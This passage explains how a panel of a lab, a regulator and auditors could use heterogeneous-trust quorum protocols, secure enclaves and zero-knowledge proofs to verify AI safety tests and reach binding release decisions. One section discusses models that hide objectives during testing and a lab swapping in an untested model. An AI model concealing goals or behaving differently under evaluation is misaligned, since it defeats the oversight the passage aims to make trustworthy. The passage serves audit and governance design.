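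These additions also repair the other three broken pairs, as long as nobody lists a new party together with an old one. X and Y have their own lists, so the panel has to rerun the test on every pair that includes X or Y.

A panel should check that it needs more members before it recruits them. *Distributed Protocols and Heterogeneous Trust* (Sheff, van Renesse and Myers, 2014) describes five participants with differing suspicions. Alice thinks that only Bob can fail, and that he may lie. The other four think that Alice may lie and that one of the four may crash. They want an agreement that usually takes a single round of messages, and the standard protocol for this needs at least nine participants to tolerate one liar and one crash. Sheff and colleagues adapted the protocol to each participant's suspicions, and the original five were enough. L and G cannot use this remedy with their new lists,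 because B3 rules out every choice of quorums.

### Removing the reason for a suspicion

If L and G can't find anyone whom they see in the right way, they can look at why they listed each other's allies. G fears {L, A1, A2} because L could alter the auditors' reports. If G could check those reports without relying on L or the auditors, it could go back to listing {L, A1} and {A2} separately.

That alone would not be enough, because L's quorum {L, A1, A2} and G's quorum {G, A2, S} would share only A2, whom both still suspect. But if the same check convinced L that A2 could not misreport a result, L could take A2 off its list. L's list would then be {G, S} and {A1}, G would have its original list, and all ten pairs would pass. L would still depend on A2 to take part, since a check on reports can't stop an auditor from staying silent.

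Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of such a check. It uses an enclave, a sealed section of a computer that encrypts its memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. In the illustration it would work like this:

1. A2 and G agree on the test questions and on the code that runs them.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement identifying both, which L and A2 can check.
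3. L sends in the model and A2 sends in the test, each encrypted with the enclave's key, so that L never sees the questions and A2 never sees the model.
4. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. It publishes this in a public log with a signed statement that ties the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions.
5. Customers who later use the model through another enclave can check that its fingerprint matches the one in the log.

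L could no longer change a failing score to a pass, and A2 could not invent a failure. L also could not submit one model for testing and then sell a different one through the enclave without being noticed.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to fit into the enclave's memory. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The enclave cost $5.80 for every 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), compared with $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on the graphics processor, which is the usual way to run such a model. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics processor and about 110 times slower. Most of the difference came from having no graphics processor, and they expected a production version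 with secure graphics processors to cost perhaps five times the normal amount. In 2025 such processors could not yet share one protected model, which would exclude the largest models.

The parties also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, in this case Amazon Web Services. Everything else depends on its signing key, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves of this type. For the B3 test, the maker is in the same position as X, so one maker isn't enough if L and G both think it could fail. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose whose signature to accept. This is the same repair as adding Y, but it puts L's model and A2's questions in several enclaves, and a break in any one of them could expose both.

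### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware maker. It is a mathematical method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. L could publish a fingerprint of its model and then prove to G that this model gave a particular answer to an agreed question, while keeping the model's parameters secret. G could check the proof on its own, even months later.

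In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a system for running audits this way. They state that it moves trust elsewhere without eliminating it. G has to rely on the mathematics, the software that generates the proofs, and the link between the fingerprint and the model. Some proof methods also need a one-off setup procedure, which outsiders should be able to observe.

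The proof covers only the model that L has fingerprinted. L could prove everything about that model and run a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare this danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test. Ruling it out requires a check on the running service, such as an enclave, so a panel that chose proofs to avoid trusting a chip maker might have to trust one anyway.

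Computing time is the larger obstacle. A very small model, with 110 parameters, normally took about 5 millionths of a second to produce an answer, but proving that answer took around 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long. Earlier studies that Scaramuzza and colleagues cite found that secure hardware at worst roughly doubled the running time, though on different models. The largest model in their own tests had 3.5 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of the one in the enclave experiment. On that evidence, proofs are practical for single answers from small models but far from practical for a full set of safety tests on a frontier model.

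### Several checks that should not fail together

Both methods check a model that L has declared. Neither would reveal a more capable model that L had trained in secret. Research on treaties between states has dealt with this more fully, because each government expects the other to hide things. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task in two: confirming that declared uses of large computing clusters follow the rules, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six layers of checks:

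- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering by governments

Each layer, when fully developed, is meant to verify compliance by itself. This applies the reasoning behind X and Y on a larger scale. Two governments that both doubt the chips can still rely on the intercepting devices, if they don't think the chips and the devices could fail together. For the same reason, Baker and colleagues want both sides to inspect the devices, and they treat untrusted chip suppliers as a severe problem for the first layer.

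They call the layers "largely independent", and a panel should examine that claim as critically as it would a claim that two auditors are independent. Whistleblowing and interviews both depend on staff being willing to tell the truth, so staff loyal to their employer could defeat both. If one supplier made both the chips and the intercepting devices, those two layers would not be independent either.

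The checks that rely on people need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. The hardware layers need much more research, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round them until that research is done. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also doubted that existing AI chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, but they argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. For instance, inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras instead of relying on chips that report their own location. A panel dealing with one company has an easier task than two rival governments, and G may have legal powers to enter L's premises that no foreign inspector would have.

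### When the test cannot support the claim

All these methods can show that somebody ran the agreed test on the right model, but the test may be a poor guide to what the panel wants to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that this is already true of the most serious risks. For example, laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, but most tests only record what the model does. A model that hides an objective during the test produces the same record as a model that never had one, so a good score doesn't rule out a hidden objective. Scher and Thiergart also concede that there may still be no effective way to check many important properties, even if the security problems are solved.

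The objection is sound, and better enclaves or proofs don't resolve it, but it applies to some claims much more than to others. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased in a specified way or has a particular capability. A model that gives working instructions for an attack has shown that it can, but one that doesn't may be unable to, may be holding back, or may have been asked in the wrong way. Verified results therefore give the panel firmer grounds for stopping a release than for approving one.

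Tests of the model's internals could narrow the gap. Seth and Sankarapu recommend several, including linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They cite experiments in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those experiments needed internal access that independent evaluators generally don't have. An enclave might provide it, since A2 could run a probe there without holding a copy of the model. However, Schnabl and colleagues tested only outward behaviour, and Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question.

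The panel can therefore use verified evidence for statements such as "this model scored below the agreed limit on this test", and shorten its lists for those statements. Whether the score makes the model safe enough to release is still a matter of judgement. If G still thinks L could sway both auditors' judgement, it has to keep {L, A1, A2} on its list for that question, and the panel will need X.

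## Choosing what the parties must agree on

With its original five lists, the panel passes the B3 test and has a consistent set of quorums. Whether those quorums are enough depends on how much its members need to agree on. They may only need to ensure that everyone who receives L's test report receives the same one (consistent broadcast). Making sure that everyone receives the report (reliable broadcast) is harder, and getting five parties with different opinions to settle on one ruling (consensus) is harder still.

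### Three tasks

In *consistent broadcast*, one party sends a statement to all the others, and no two of them accept different versions of it. They all eventually accept the statement if the sender is correct, but some may accept nothing if the sender is faulty. The panel could circulate test results this way, because G and A2 must not work from different scores for the same test. A dishonest L could leave G without a score, but this does little harm because G can refuse to approve anything until it has one.

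*Reliable broadcast* adds a condition called totality, which means that if one party accepts a statement, they all do. Warnings need totality. Suppose A2 reports that someone has stolen a copy of L's model. If S accepts the warning and G never does, S may suspend its tests while G keeps preparing to approve the release.

In *consensus*, each party can start with its own proposal, and they must all reach the same decision. If every correct party proposes the same answer, the decision must be that answer. The panel needs consensus if L, G and the auditors each have a view on whether to release the model and their views count equally.

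The parties may not need consensus if one of them has the authority to decide. If the law lets G alone license a model, G can decide by itself and broadcast the ruling, and the others only have to receive the same one. *Symmetry all the way down* cites several computer systems that already use consistent broadcast as a building block in place of consensus. Consistent broadcast is the easier task, and it can also be faster. The Sui blockchain, a transaction record that many computers maintain together, cut its delays to about a quarter of their previous length with a procedure that uses consistent instead of reliable broadcast, according to *DAG-based Consensus with Asymmetric Trust* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2025).

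### Consistent broadcast with signed acknowledgements

The panel could adapt a procedure from Cachin and Tackmann. If L has a test report to circulate, it works like this:

1. L sends the report to G, A1, A2 and S.
2. Each party, including L, signs an acknowledgement of the first version it receives and sends it to all the others. The acknowledgement names the case and includes a digital fingerprint of the report. A correct party never acknowledges a second version.
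3. Each party waits until every member of one of its own quorums has acknowledged the same version. It then accepts that version.

Cachin and Tackmann's procedure needs channels on which each party can tell who sent a message, but not signatures. Signatures let a party keep an acknowledgement as evidence to show others. Naming the case in each acknowledgement stops anyone from reusing it for a later decision.

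Suppose L and A1 conspire to mislead G. L sends G a report that says "clear", and sends A2 and S the true report, which says "not clear". L and A1 both acknowledge "clear" to G and "not clear" to A2 and S. G now has acknowledgements of "clear" from L, A1 and itself, but it accepts neither version because each of its quorums includes A2 or S, and both have acknowledged "not clear". A2 and S each have acknowledgements of "not clear" from L, A1, A2 and S, which form a quorum for both of them, so they accept the true report.

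G does not believe that the model is clear, so the trick has failed. The overlap that B3 guarantees prevented it, because a correct party in two quorums acknowledges only one version. But G still has no report, although A2 and S have one.

### A second exchange brings in the party left out

Reliable broadcast closes this gap with another exchange of messages. Cachin and Tackmann adapted it from a standard procedure for parties that share the same trust assumptions. Once a party has collected a quorum of acknowledgements, it tells the others that it is ready to accept the report. It then waits to accept until every member of a quorum has said it is ready to accept the same version.

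A party also declares itself ready when it hears the same declaration from every member of a *core set*, a group that does not fit inside any of the party's fail-prone sets. If the party's trust assumption holds, at least one member of that group must be correct.

In the example, A2 and S declare themselves ready for "not clear". G has listed A2 and S separately but never together, so the two form a core set for G. If G's list is right, they can't both be lying. G therefore declares itself ready for "not clear" too, even though L told it the opposite. G, A2 and S have now all declared, and together they form a quorum for each of the three, so they all accept the true report.

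### Wise parties, guilds and depth

G could recover because G, A2 and S could all rely on one another. Whether such a group exists depends on which parties actually fail. Nobody on the panel knows this for certain, but the panel can work through the possibilities in advance.

A correct party is *wise* if the parties that fail all belong to one of its fail-prone sets, and *naive* otherwise. A *guild* is a group of wise parties that contains a quorum for each of its members. If L and A1 fail, then G, A2 and S are all wise, and they form a guild because {G, A2, S} is a quorum for each of them.

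The procedures give naive parties much weaker guarantees. In Cachin and Tackmann's six-process example, processes 1, 2 and 3 form a guild, process 6 is naive, and processes 4 and 5 are faulty and send out two versions of a message. After consistent broadcast, process 1 has accepted one version, process 6 has accepted the other, and processes 2 and 3 have accepted neither. With the second exchange, the whole guild accepts process 1's version, and process 6 accepts nothing.

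*Depth* describes the cases between having a guild and having no help. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* defines it in steps. Every correct party has depth 0. A party has depth 1 if it has a quorum whose members are all correct, depth 2 if it has a quorum whose members all have depth 1, and so on. A party's depth is normally the highest number it reaches. Naive parties have depth 0, wise parties have at least 1, and members of a guild have infinite depth because they can rely on one another at every step.

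A panel can find everyone's depth by elimination:

1. Choose a combination of failures and cross out the faulty parties.
2. Cross out every remaining party that no longer has a complete quorum, and give it depth 0.
3. Repeat with the parties that are left. Those crossed out in the second pass have depth 1, those crossed out in the third have depth 2, and so on.
4. Stop when a pass crosses out nobody. Any parties still left form a guild.

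If G and S fail together, a combination nobody listed, only L, A1 and A2 remain after the first step. Each of their quorums includes G or S, so the first pass crosses out all three parties. They have depth 0, and *Symmetry all the way down* reports that no task is solvable at that depth.

The five-party panel has only two possible outcomes because its members' lists are so alike. Any failure that the members listed leaves all the correct parties in a guild, and any other failure leaves them all at depth 0.

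Intermediate depths appear when the lists differ more. *Symmetry all the way down* has an example with five processes. If process 5 fails, the elimination goes as follows:

- Process 4 goes first, since all its quorums include process 5. It has depth 0.
- Processes 2 and 3 go next. Each has one quorum without process 5, but that quorum includes process 4. They have depth 1.
- Process 1 goes last. It needs only itself and process 2, so it has depth 2.

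Process 1 has made the best choice for this failure, but it still can't rely on the others indefinitely. Process 2 is correct and wise, but it depends on process 4, which depends on a failed process.

### Why passing the B3 test is not enough

B3 ensures that quorums overlap, but not that the correct members of a quorum can carry out their part of the protocol. Earlier work had shown that reliable broadcast and consensus need quorums that overlap suitably and remain available when some parties fail. *Quorum Subsumption for Heterogeneous Quorum Systems* (Li, Chan and Lesani, 2023) proved that these two properties are not sufficient, but that adding a third, quorum subsumption, makes them so. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* compares this requirement to a guild, because it calls for a well-behaved group that contains a quorum for every member.

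The same paper gives a counterexample showing what goes wrong without it. Six parties have lists that pass B3, and their quorums are as follows.

| Party | Quorums | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | {3, 4} and {4, 5, 6} | Correct |
| 3 | {3, 5, 6} | Correct |
| 4 | {4, 5, 6} | Correct |
| 5 and 6 | {3, 5, 6} | Faulty |

Parties 1 and 2 have chosen well, because {3, 4} is a quorum for both and all its members are correct. Party 5 sends out a report. Parties 5 and 6 follow the procedure with parties 2 and 4, but send nothing to 1 or 3.

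Party 4 hears from 5 and 6, the other members of its only quorum, so it takes part normally. Party 2 hears from 4, 5 and 6, which is a full quorum, so it accepts the report. It has no reason to hold back, because it would receive the same messages if 5 and 6 were honest and party 3 were merely slow.

Party 3 also relies on parties 5 and 6, but it hears nothing from them, so it never begins. Party 1 hears from party 4 but cannot complete either quorum, because {3, 4} also requires party 3 and {4, 5, 6} also requires parties 5 and 6. Party 1 will therefore wait forever for a report that party 2 has already accepted.

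Elimination shows the same problem. Crossing out 5 and 6 leaves parties 3 and 4 without a quorum, so both have depth 0. Crossing out 3 and 4 then leaves parties 1 and 2 without a quorum, so both have depth 1. Parties 1 and 2 were right to trust that 3 and 4 were honest, but party 3 could not act without the two parties that failed. When A2 puts S in one of its quorums, it should therefore check which other parties S needs before it can act.

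The proof covers *quorum-based* procedures, in which a party answers only after hearing from every member of one of its quorums, and reacts only to the sender and to members of its quorums. Party 1 would therefore ignore party 2 even if party 2 told it about the report. Organisations need not be so strict. A regulator that heard from an outsider about a missing report would probably ask for a copy, although it would still have to decide whether to believe what it received.

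### How much depth each task needs

A procedure solves a task at a given depth if its guarantees hold for every party of at least that depth. *Symmetry all the way down* collects the best results so far.

| Task | Lowest depth with a known procedure | Depths proved insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent broadcast | 1 | 0 |
| Reliable broadcast | 3 | 0 and 1 |
| Consensus | 10 | 0 and 1 |

Nobody knows whether depth 2 is enough for reliable broadcast. For consensus, the true minimum could be anything from 2 to 10. (The main theorem in *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* gives the figure of 10, although the paper's conclusion has 9.)

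The numbers grow because each exchange of messages can use up a level of depth. When a correct party starts a reliable broadcast, all the correct parties acknowledge the statement. A party of depth 1 has a quorum of only correct parties, so it is sure to receive a full set of acknowledgements and declare itself ready. A party of depth 2 has a quorum of parties that are sure to declare themselves ready, so it is sure to accept.

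The third level covers a faulty sender. One party may have accepted the statement because of messages that the faulty parties sent only to it. The other wise parties will still hear from the correct members of that party's quorum, which form a core set for each of them, and will confirm that they have heard. Parties of depth 2 receive a quorum of these confirmations and declare themselves ready again. Parties of depth 3 then receive a quorum of the new declarations and accept. The procedure takes three rounds of messages if things go well and five otherwise.

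This improves on Cachin and Tackmann's version, which guarantees acceptance only for members of the largest guild. A party of depth 3 is now guaranteed to receive what the others receive, even if there is no guild.

In each round of the consensus procedure, the parties exchange proposals in several stages. Each party ends with a possible answer and a grade from 0 to 2 for how firmly the exchange supports it. Only parties of depth 8 are guaranteed to get this far. The parties then reveal a shared random bit, or coin toss, which raises the required depth to 9. A party settles on its answer if it has grade 2 and the coin matches the answer; otherwise it starts another round. Each toss has an even chance of bringing the parties' proposals together, so this takes two rounds on average. The proof requires at least one party of depth 10.

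The coin creates a new trust problem because the procedure relies on a trusted dealer to prepare all the coins beforehand and give each party its shares of them. If L, G and the auditors all trusted the same dealer, the panel might instead ask the dealer to rule on the release.

On a small panel, any party that reaches depth 10 must belong to a guild. Each pass of the elimination crosses out at least one party, or it stops and leaves a guild. With five parties there can be at most five such passes, so no party can have a finite depth above 4. A finite depth of 10 requires at least eleven correct parties. Until someone finds a less demanding procedure, a small panel that wants consensus under these conditions should check that each failure it hopes to survive leaves a guild.

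The consensus procedure also requires the parties to know one another's lists. The only procedure in the comparison that works with private lists comes from Stellar, a payment network whose members choose whom to trust. That procedure requires infinite depth and a communication network that eventually delivers messages on time.

### Standard procedures may not carry over

The broadcast procedures above came from replacing the shared quorums in a well-known method with each party's own. That substitution does not always work. Amores-Sesar and colleagues tried it on gather, a procedure in which everyone contributes an item and finishes with a collection of items. The collections may differ but must have a large part in common. A panel might want this when every member submits evidence and nobody can wait for the last submission.

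A counting argument proves that three rounds of exchanging collections are enough when trust is shared. Amores-Sesar and colleagues found a set of separate trust assumptions for which the same three rounds can leave the parties without the required common part, so they had to design a new procedure with additional exchanges. A panel that copies a voting or reporting procedure from a group whose members share one list of suspects should therefore not assume that the procedure's guarantees still hold.

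### What signatures and deadlines change

All the depths above assume that messages can take any length of time and that parties cannot sign them. Organisations can usually do better, since they can sign documents and set deadlines.

| What the panel can rely on | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Neither | The three tasks, at the depths given above |
| Signatures only | Parties can pass on proof of what others said, but consensus remains impossible if a third or more of the parties may be faulty |
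| Deadlines only | All wise parties can receive the same statement whenever the lists pass B3 |
| Both | All correct parties can receive the same statement, however many others are faulty |

Signatures would have been enough in the six-party example. Party 2 could have sent party 1 the signed acknowledgements from parties 4, 5 and 6, who form one of party 1's quorums. This would have worked because parties 1 and 2 have the same quorums. When parties have different quorums, acknowledgements that satisfy one may not satisfy another.

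Two results seem to conflict only because they make different assumptions about message delays. Damgård and colleagues claimed that B3 is enough for broadcast, assuming that messages arrive within a known time. Li and colleagues showed that B3 is not enough when delays are unlimited. A party can treat silence as a failure to reply only when it knows how long messages can take.

Signatures and deadlines are far more powerful together than either is alone. In 1983, Dolev and Strong showed how to broadcast a statement to all correct parties within *t* + 1 rounds when at most *t* parties are faulty, where *t* can be any number smaller than the number of parties. According to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), the parties must proceed in step, with each message arriving in the round in which it was sent, and they must all be able to check signatures that nobody can forge.

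Suppose the panel wants to allow for two faulty members, so it needs three rounds. L signs its report and sends it to everyone in the first round. After that, the parties follow these rules:

1. In each round, a party counts a version of the report only if it carries at least as many different signatures as the number of the round, and one of them is L's. In the third round, for example, a version needs three signatures.
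2. The first time a party counts a version, it adds its own signature and sends the result to everyone in the next round.
3. After the last round, a party that has counted exactly one version accepts it. If it has counted none, or more than one, it records that L has made no valid report.

Again let L and A1 conspire. L sends "clear" to G, A2 and S in the first round, but also gives A1 a signed "not clear" version. In the second round, A1 adds its signature and shows this version only to G. If the procedure stopped there, G would have both versions and the others only one, and they would disagree about whether L had made a valid report. In the third round, G adds its signature and sends the "not clear" version to A2 and S. All three now have both versions, so they reject the report.

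A1 could instead wait until the third round to show G the second version. By then the version needs three signatures, and A1 has only L's and its own. To get a third, A1 would have to show the version to a correct party earlier, and that party would have sent it to everyone. The notes *Dolev Strong Broadcast Protocol* explain that, in general, any version with *t* + 1 signatures must have at least one from a correct party. Dolev and Strong also proved that no procedure can guarantee agreement in fewer than *t* + 1 rounds, whatever messages the parties exchange.

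Four rounds are enough for the five-party panel to withstand any failures that leave at least two correct parties. If each round lasts one working day, the panel settles L's report in four working days, even if three parties conspire to confuse the other two.

The panel can use the same method to reach a decision. Each party broadcasts its vote, so all the correct parties end up with the same five entries, and they apply a rule they agreed on beforehand. If G and S fail together, they can no longer give L a vote for release and A2 a vote against. L, A1 and A2 all record that any party that signs contradictory votes has no valid vote. Without deadlines, the same failure left these three at depth 0, with no guarantees.

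The method can't ensure that the parties vote well. Suppose release needs four votes out of five, the model is safe, and L, A1 and A2 all vote for it. G and S can still block the release by voting against it, and everyone will agree on the result. Under a simple majority rule, a faulty majority could get almost any decision it wanted. To judge whether the decision is sound, the panel still needs some assumption about who might fail, but it no longer needs one to ensure that there is a single decision.

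The deadlines must also be realistic. A regulator that has to consult a minister before signing may miss a one-day round through no fault of its own, and the procedure will treat it as faulty. The panel can make the rounds longer, but the total delay is *t* + 1 rounds, so week-long rounds would take four weeks instead of four days. The panel must also decide in advance what happens to the model if a deadline passes without enough votes.

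## Turning separate trust assumptions into one common rule

In the procedures described so far, each party acts on quorums from its own list, even when the parties want a single decision. Two recent results show that the parties can instead convert their lists into one shared list and decide under that. Reliable broadcast and consensus will then work despite any failure they could have tolerated with separate lists. Separate lists tolerate more failures only for simpler tasks, such as consistent broadcast. Both results, like the depths, are based on the assumption that messages can take any length of time.

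### A shared list built from guilds

*Brief Announcement* (Cachin and Villacis, 2025) announced the earlier result, which covers failures after which a guild remains. *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* gives the full construction, which takes every guild that could remain after some combination of failures and records the set of parties outside it. The largest of these sets form the shared list.

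On the five-party panel, G, A2 and S form a guild if L and A1 fail, so {L, A1} goes on the shared list. If only G fails, the other four form a guild, so {G} goes on the list, as do {A2} and {S} for the same reason. The other four also form a guild if only L fails, but {L} is already contained in {L, A1} and needs no separate entry. The five separate lists produce the shared list {L, A1}, {G}, {A2}, {S}, which has already passed the three-set test. An earlier theorem guarantees that the shared list always passes if the separate lists satisfy B3.

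Whenever a guild exists, all the faulty parties are outside it, so one of the sets on the shared list contains them all. Switching to the shared list takes nothing from a wise party, which had already allowed for the failure, and protects a naive party, which had not. Cachin and Villacis conclude that no party has a reason to refuse. They also explain that a guild makes separate lists pointless because its members must already hold essentially the same beliefs. Michael Senn and Christian Cachin had previously shown that parties that may crash but never lie can also replace their separate lists with a shared one without making anyone worse off.

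### Replacing each member with one of its own quorums

In July 2026, *Symmetry all the way down* extended the result to failures that leave no guild, provided that at least one party has depth 2 or more. In other words, some party must have a quorum whose members each have a quorum with no faulty members. The conversion works as follows:

1. Take one quorum of one party.
2. Replace each member with one of that member's own quorums.
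3. Merge these quorums into a single set. Matching statements from everyone in that set bind the whole group.
4. Repeat this for every possible choice in step 2, and for every quorum of every party.

The parties left out of each merged quorum form a fail-prone set on the new shared list.

Replacing the members once is enough because a party with depth 2 has a quorum made up entirely of wise parties. Each of those parties has a quorum with no faulty members, and merging these quorums gives a common quorum with no faulty members, so the group can reach a decision.

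The group also can't reach two conflicting decisions, because any two merged quorums share a correct party. Each merged quorum started from some party's original quorum, which overlaps *p*'s quorum of wise parties. The merged quorum therefore contains a full quorum for at least one wise party, and the quorums of two wise parties always share a correct party.

The new list passes the three-set test for a similar reason. Suppose three of its sets, *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃, covered everyone. The original quorums behind *N*₁ and *N*₂ share some party *i*, whose own list must allow for both *N*₁ and *N*₂. The original quorums behind *N*₂ and *N*₃ share some party *j*, whose own list must allow for both *N*₂ and *N*₃. Then *i* and *j* both thought *N*₂ could fail, and *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ together cover everyone, which contradicts B3.

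### What the conversion keeps and what it drops

The five-process example in which process 1 reached depth 2 has these quorums:

| Process | Quorums |
|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3, 5} |
| 2 | {2, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} |
| 3 | {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 5} |
| 4 | {2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 5} |
| 5 | {2, 3, 4, 5} and {1, 2, 3, 5} |

Starting from process 1's quorum {1, 2}, replacing process 1 with {1, 2} and process 2 with {2, 3, 4} gives the merged quorum {1, 2, 3, 4}. If process 2 contributes {1, 2, 3, 5} instead, the merged quorum is {1, 2, 3, 5}. Every other choice gives one of these two sets or a larger one, so the shared list consists of {5} and {4}.

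The shared list covers the failure of process 4 or process 5, the only failures that leave a party with depth 2 or more. The separate lists seem to tolerate far more, because process 1 allows for 3, 4 and 5 failing together, and at least one process allows for each single failure. No shared list could include all of these, since {3, 4, 5}, {1} and {2} together cover everyone. But if 3, 4 and 5 fail, process 1 has depth 1 and process 2 has depth 0, so reliable broadcast and consensus are impossible anyway. They are also impossible if process 1, 2 or 3 fails alone, because no remaining party has a depth above 1.

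If process 5 fails, the common rule improves the outcome because {1, 2, 3, 4} is then a quorum with no faulty members. All four processes receive the decision, including process 4, which had depth 0. Although there is no guild, they can run an ordinary consensus procedure for parties with a shared list. A panel whose members know one another's lists therefore needs only a party of depth 2, not depth 10, and does not have to require that every failure leaves a guild.

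The conversion is not designed to find the best possible rule. *Symmetry all the way down* points out that simply requiring any four of the five processes would tolerate the failure of any one, including process 1, 2 or 3.

### Checking a set of signatures in two steps

Building the whole common rule can take a long time. The panel's five lists give 17 quorums, and replacing their members in every possible way produces 2,025 combinations, almost all of them duplicates or larger than necessary. Larger groups can have exponentially many quorums. Fortunately, the parties only need to know whether the signatures they have received are enough, and *Symmetry all the way down* gives a quick way to find out:

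1. Keep every party that has at least one quorum made up entirely of signatories.
2. See whether any party has a quorum made up entirely of the parties kept. If so, the signatures bind everyone.

This takes at most two checks for each party, or ten for the panel. In the five-process example, signatures from 1 and 2 would satisfy process 1 but don't bind the group, because the first step keeps only process 1 and no process has a quorum consisting of process 1 alone. Signatures from 2, 3, 4 and 5 don't bind the group either. Processes 2, 4 and 5 each have a complete quorum among the signatories, but process 3 needs process 1, and without process 3 no quorum remains complete in the second step.

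For the panel, the check gives these results:

| Signatories | Parties kept in the first step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| G, A2, S | G, A2, S | Yes |
| L, A1, A2, S | L, A1, A2, S | Yes |
| L, A1, G | None | No |

Any four parties can bind the panel, but the only group of three that can is G, A2 and S. These results correspond to the shared list {L, A1}, {G}, {A2}, {S}, which the guilds also produced. The panel acts as four blocks, one of which may fail, and a decision needs three of them. L and A1 form one block, which counts only if both sign. If G and S have signed, for example, A1's signature adds nothing unless L also signs.

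With signatures and enforced deadlines, the panel can also use this rule to decide which votes are enough.

As in the five-process example, another rule tolerates more failures. If L had no vote and any three of A1, G, A2 and S could bind the panel, the panel would survive L failing together with any one of the others. This covers every case on the converted list and adds three pairs. The conversion guarantees that the parties lose nothing they could have used, but they should still look for a simpler rule that tolerates more failures.

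The parties can't simply adopt the quorums of whichever one will have the greatest depth, because depth depends on which parties fail, and nobody knows that in advance.

### Who has to share a suspicion

Under the depth requirement, a suspected failure affects the panel's common rule only if some party has a quorum whose members all allowed for it. {L, A1} remains on the panel's list because G, A2 and S, who form a quorum, all listed it.

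Suppose instead that only G fears that L and A1 will fail together, only L fears this of G and S, and only A1 doubts A2. A2 and S suspect nobody, so each acts only when all five parties agree. The lists pass B3, but every merged quorum contains the whole panel, so the common rule is unanimity and one silent party can block any decision. Each suspicion could still protect the party that holds it when L circulates a test report, but none helps the panel reach a joint decision.

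A party that wants the common rule to cover some danger must therefore persuade enough others to list it, unless they already share the suspicion. For a binding decision, the separate lists serve as evidence for writing the common rule, and keeping them separate afterwards doesn't protect against any more failures.

### Where separate lists still help

No conversion can do the same for every failure that leaves a party at depth 1. *Symmetry all the way down* proves this with three parties that suspect one another in a circle, like L, G and A1 in the earlier example. L's quorum is {L, A1}, G's is {G, L} and A1's is {A1, G}. If any one of them fails, one of the other two has depth 1.

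A shared rule would have to survive each of these failures, so it would need a quorum inside each pair. A quorum of one party won't work. If L alone were a quorum, every other quorum would have to include L in order to overlap with it, and the group could do nothing when L failed. All three pairs must therefore be quorums. But {L, A1} and {A1, G} share only A1, which may be the faulty party. This is the familiar problem of three parties and one liar. (The proof concerns conversions that promise to preserve every failure at a given depth, and leaves open whether some other way of classifying failures would allow more.)

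In these cases, separate lists help with tasks that need only depth 1, such as consistent broadcast and keeping a shared record that one party updates and the others read. In Cachin and Tackmann's procedure for such a record, the writer signs each entry and waits until a quorum has stored it, and a reader asks one of its own quorums for the latest entry. The procedure works if both the writer and the reader are wise.

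It can fail when either is naive. In their example, processes 2 and 4 are faulty, process 3 is wise and process 1 is naive. Process 1 writes a new entry, and everyone except process 3 confirms it, which is enough for process 1. When process 3 then reads the record, it finds the old entry in its own copy, and processes 2 and 4 send it the old entry too. Processes 2, 3 and 4 form a quorum for process 3, so it accepts the outdated entry. If the panel kept a register of cleared models this way, a correct auditor could find a model still listed as cleared after another correct party had withdrawn the clearance.

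Members of a panel could keep their own lists for deciding which test reports and records to accept, and use the common rule for decisions that bind all of them.

### Every party has to know the same lists

The parties can calculate the common rule only if they know all the lists. If they don't, the theorem still guarantees that a suitable shared list exists, but they have no established way to find it. *Symmetry all the way down* leaves this problem open because parties that exchange their lists may lie about them, give different parties different lists or report lists that fail B3.

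Suppose L and A1 both claim to suspect {G, A2, S}, which would make {L, A1} a quorum for each of them. Without a B3 test first, the two-step check would accept signatures from L and A1 alone as binding for the panel. The B3 test detects this because {G, A2, S} and G's set {L, A1} together cover the panel. But L and A1 have then prevented the panel from having any common rule.

False lists that pass B3 do less harm, because the proof relies on the lists of wise parties and needs the other lists only to be compatible with them. If L and A1 are faulty and everyone receives the same five lists, the false lists from L and A1 can't produce two conflicting decisions or block a decision that G, A2 and S all support. The false lists may still make the panel less able to cope with other failures.

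L could also send G its real list and send A2 one that includes {G, S}. G would calculate a working rule, while A2 would find that the lists are incompatible and no rule exists. If the parties send out their lists by Dolev and Strong's method, which doesn't depend on the lists, all the correct parties end up with the same five entries, though the method can't reveal whether an entry is sincere.

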